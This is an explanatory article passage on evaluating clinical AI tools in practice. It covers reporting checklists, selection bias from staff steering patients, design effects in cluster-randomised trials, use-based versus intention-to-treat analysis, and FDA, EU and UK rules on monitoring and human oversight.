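The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, still lists the 2022 version of DECIDE-AI. Related checklists cover other stages. SPIRIT-AI applies to a trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to its finished report, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains. In February 2026, another group published *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, which covers the kind of model that Penda uses but does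 not replace DECIDE-AI.

In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked how completely 19 studies reported their work on AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually narrows the field of vision. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the general reporting items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None reported how often people used the tool, what training they had or how the workflow changed.

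This probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the studies came out before the guideline, and none of the 19 cited it. More importantly, Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent. Some of the papers, such as one that compares different algorithms on the same eye scans, look like laboratory work with data from consenting patients, and would have had no users whose training or workflow they could report.

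The review by Naye and colleagues is a fairer test because all eleven of its studies involved health professionals using AI in primary care, but the results are hardly better. Only two studies specified in advance which harms to look for, and none reported involving patients in the evaluation.

### Counting the people who are not there

A usage log should include the number of patients for whom clinicians could have used the tool. This is often the most useful number in the log, but the software may not record it. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a clinic that used the tool 100 times used it for a larger share of eligible patients than one that used it 50 times. The log should also record when the advice appeared and when the clinician made the decision, so that researchers can exclude advice that arrived too late.

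Reasons for departing from the protocol are harder to collect. Asking at every dismissed alert would annoy clinicians, as the reminders at Mayo did, and they would soon click on whichever reason was listed first. Asking about one dismissal in ten, with a few options and space for a comment, would give rougher data but more honest answers. Staff must also trust that their manager will not use the answers against them, because a nurse who expects a reprimand for sparing a patient a journey will not write it down.

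Some departures change who is in the study, which can bias its main results. Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic and 20 of them would give ungradable photographs. The nurses have a good idea which patients will be difficult, and they steer 10 of those 20 away. The study then records 10 ungradable results among 90 patients, or 11%, although the true figure is 20%.

The bias arises because the nurses are good at guessing which patients will be difficult. If they had turned away 10 patients at random, about 2 of the 20 difficult patients would have been among them, leaving 18 in 90, which is still 20%. But nurses' guesses are rarely random. They can see who is elderly, for example, and older patients' photographs fail more often.

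To detect this, a study has to count everyone who was eligible, including those who did not join. If researchers know that 10 of the 100 patients are missing, they can at least report that the true rate is between 10% and 20%, depending on how the missing photographs would have turned out. Naye and colleagues marked down both cluster-randomised trials in their review for a related problem with how and when participants were identified and recruited. Staff who already know that their clinic has the tool can influence which patients enter the trial.

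Researchers should report results for each clinic, under code names if necessary, because an average can hide the fact that one clinic uses a tool for everybody and another has switched it off. They should also give the number of patients alongside each percentage. A clinic that used the tool in 10 of 20 eligible visits could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%, so a ranking of such clinics would mostly reflect chance.

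### Why a trial needs many clinics

Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. They live in the same area and see the same staff, so the fiftieth patient from a clinic adds less new information than the first. The design effect measures how much this costs a cluster-randomised trial:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinic, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. The ICC is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients from different clinics, and 1 if everyone at a clinic has the same outcome.

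With 50 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial with 2,000 patients in 40 clinics provides about as much information as one with 580 independent patients (2,000 ÷ 3.45). The table shows two ways to double the trial's size.

| Clinics | Patients per clinic | Total patients | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
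| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.95 | 670 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 3.45 | 1,160 |

Doubling the number of clinics doubles the information, while doubling the patients at each clinic adds only about 16%. With an ICC of 0.05, a clinic provides no more information than 20 independent patients would, however many it enrols, so 40 clinics provide no more than 800 would. But adding clinics is expensive, because each one needs equipment and training.

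Uneven use can make this worse. If one clinic uses an effective tool for every patient and the next hardly opens it, outcomes will differ more between clinics than they did before the tool arrived, and the ICC will rise. At an ICC of 0.10, the same 2,000 patients would be worth about 340. Researchers who take their ICC from ordinary care may therefore plan too small a trial for precisely the kind of tool whose use varies most. (The formula also assumes clinics of equal size. Unequal ones, like Penda's, usually lose more information.)

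### Two questions for one trial

A manager deciding whether to buy a tool needs an intention-to-treat analysis, which estimates the effect of providing it. A use-based analysis estimates the tool's effect on the patients for whom staff use it. A developer needs that estimate to decide whether to improve the algorithm or the training, and a doctor needs it to decide whether to use the tool for the next patient.

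Comparing users with non-users is a bad way to get the second number, for the same reasons as with the AI stethoscope, where GPs chose whom to examine. A better method is to divide the difference in outcomes between the randomised groups by the difference in use. Suppose that providing a tool leads to 2 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and that staff use it on 10% of patients in the clinics that have it and on nobody elsewhere. If all the extra diagnoses come from the patients on whom staff used it, that is 2 ÷ 0.10, or 20 extra diagnoses per 1,000 such patients.

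The division also widens the uncertainty tenfold. If the interval around the 2 runs from −1 to 5, the interval around the 20 runs from −10 to 50, so an inconclusive trial stays inconclusive. The method assumes that the tool affects only the patients on whom staff use it. That would be doubtful at Penda, where clinicians seemed to learn from the warnings and may have treated other patients better too. Crediting the whole benefit to the patients with warnings would then overstate the value of each warning.

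When a tool needs no extra measurement, researchers can run it on patients in both the intervention and control groups and compare those it flags. The Mayo trial did this with patients' ECGs, so clinicians' choices did not determine who was compared. The stethoscope trial could not do the same because patients in the control practices had no recordings to analyse.

Researchers should plan both analyses before a trial starts. "Use" can mean that a clinician opened the tool, read the advice before the decision or acted on it, and researchers who choose a definition after seeing the results may pick the one that makes the tool look best. Planning also requires an estimate of how often staff will use the tool, because this affects how many patients the trial needs. That number grows with the inverse square of use, so if staff use the tool on half the eligible patients, the trial needs roughly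 four times as many as it would with full use, and if they use it on a tenth, about a hundred times as many. If expected use is that low, it would be cheaper to run a small study of how to increase it first.

### What regulators now require

In 2020, *MIT Technology Review* reported that US and European rules for medical AI focused primarily on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patients' outcomes. The report was slightly unfair, since regulators already expected makers of new devices to test whether people could use them. But Vasey and colleagues point out that even thorough testing before launch will not reliably find every problem that arises in real care.

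American regulators have since paid more attention to use, though mostly in the form of advice. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that covers AI devices over their whole life, including the user interface and risk management (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, says that the agency increasingly expects companies to monitor performance after release to notice when a tool becomes less accurate. In early 2026 the draft was still on the FDA's list of guidance to finalise, along with another on how to report tests with users. Knobbe Martens notes that even final guidance is not legally enforceable.

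American law can also exempt decision support software from device regulation if it does not analyse images or signals and if clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. The eye-screening system and the ECG software could not qualify, but an assistant that works from typed notes might. The tools with the most complicated effects on clinicians may therefore face the least scrutiny.

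The European Union's written rules go further. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices after sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Hospitals and clinics must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

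In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting serious incidents took effect in June 2025. Health service organisations in England must also prepare a safety case for the software they introduce, so the hospital, as well as the manufacturer, has to consider how hospital staff will use it.

The rules now cover much more than accuracy, especially in Europe, but none requires manufacturers or health services to publish how often each clinic uses a tool or how often staff override it. It is also unclear what hospitals do with the monitoring data they collect. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers recommending that hospitals name someone responsible for each model and decide in advance when to withdraw it, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.
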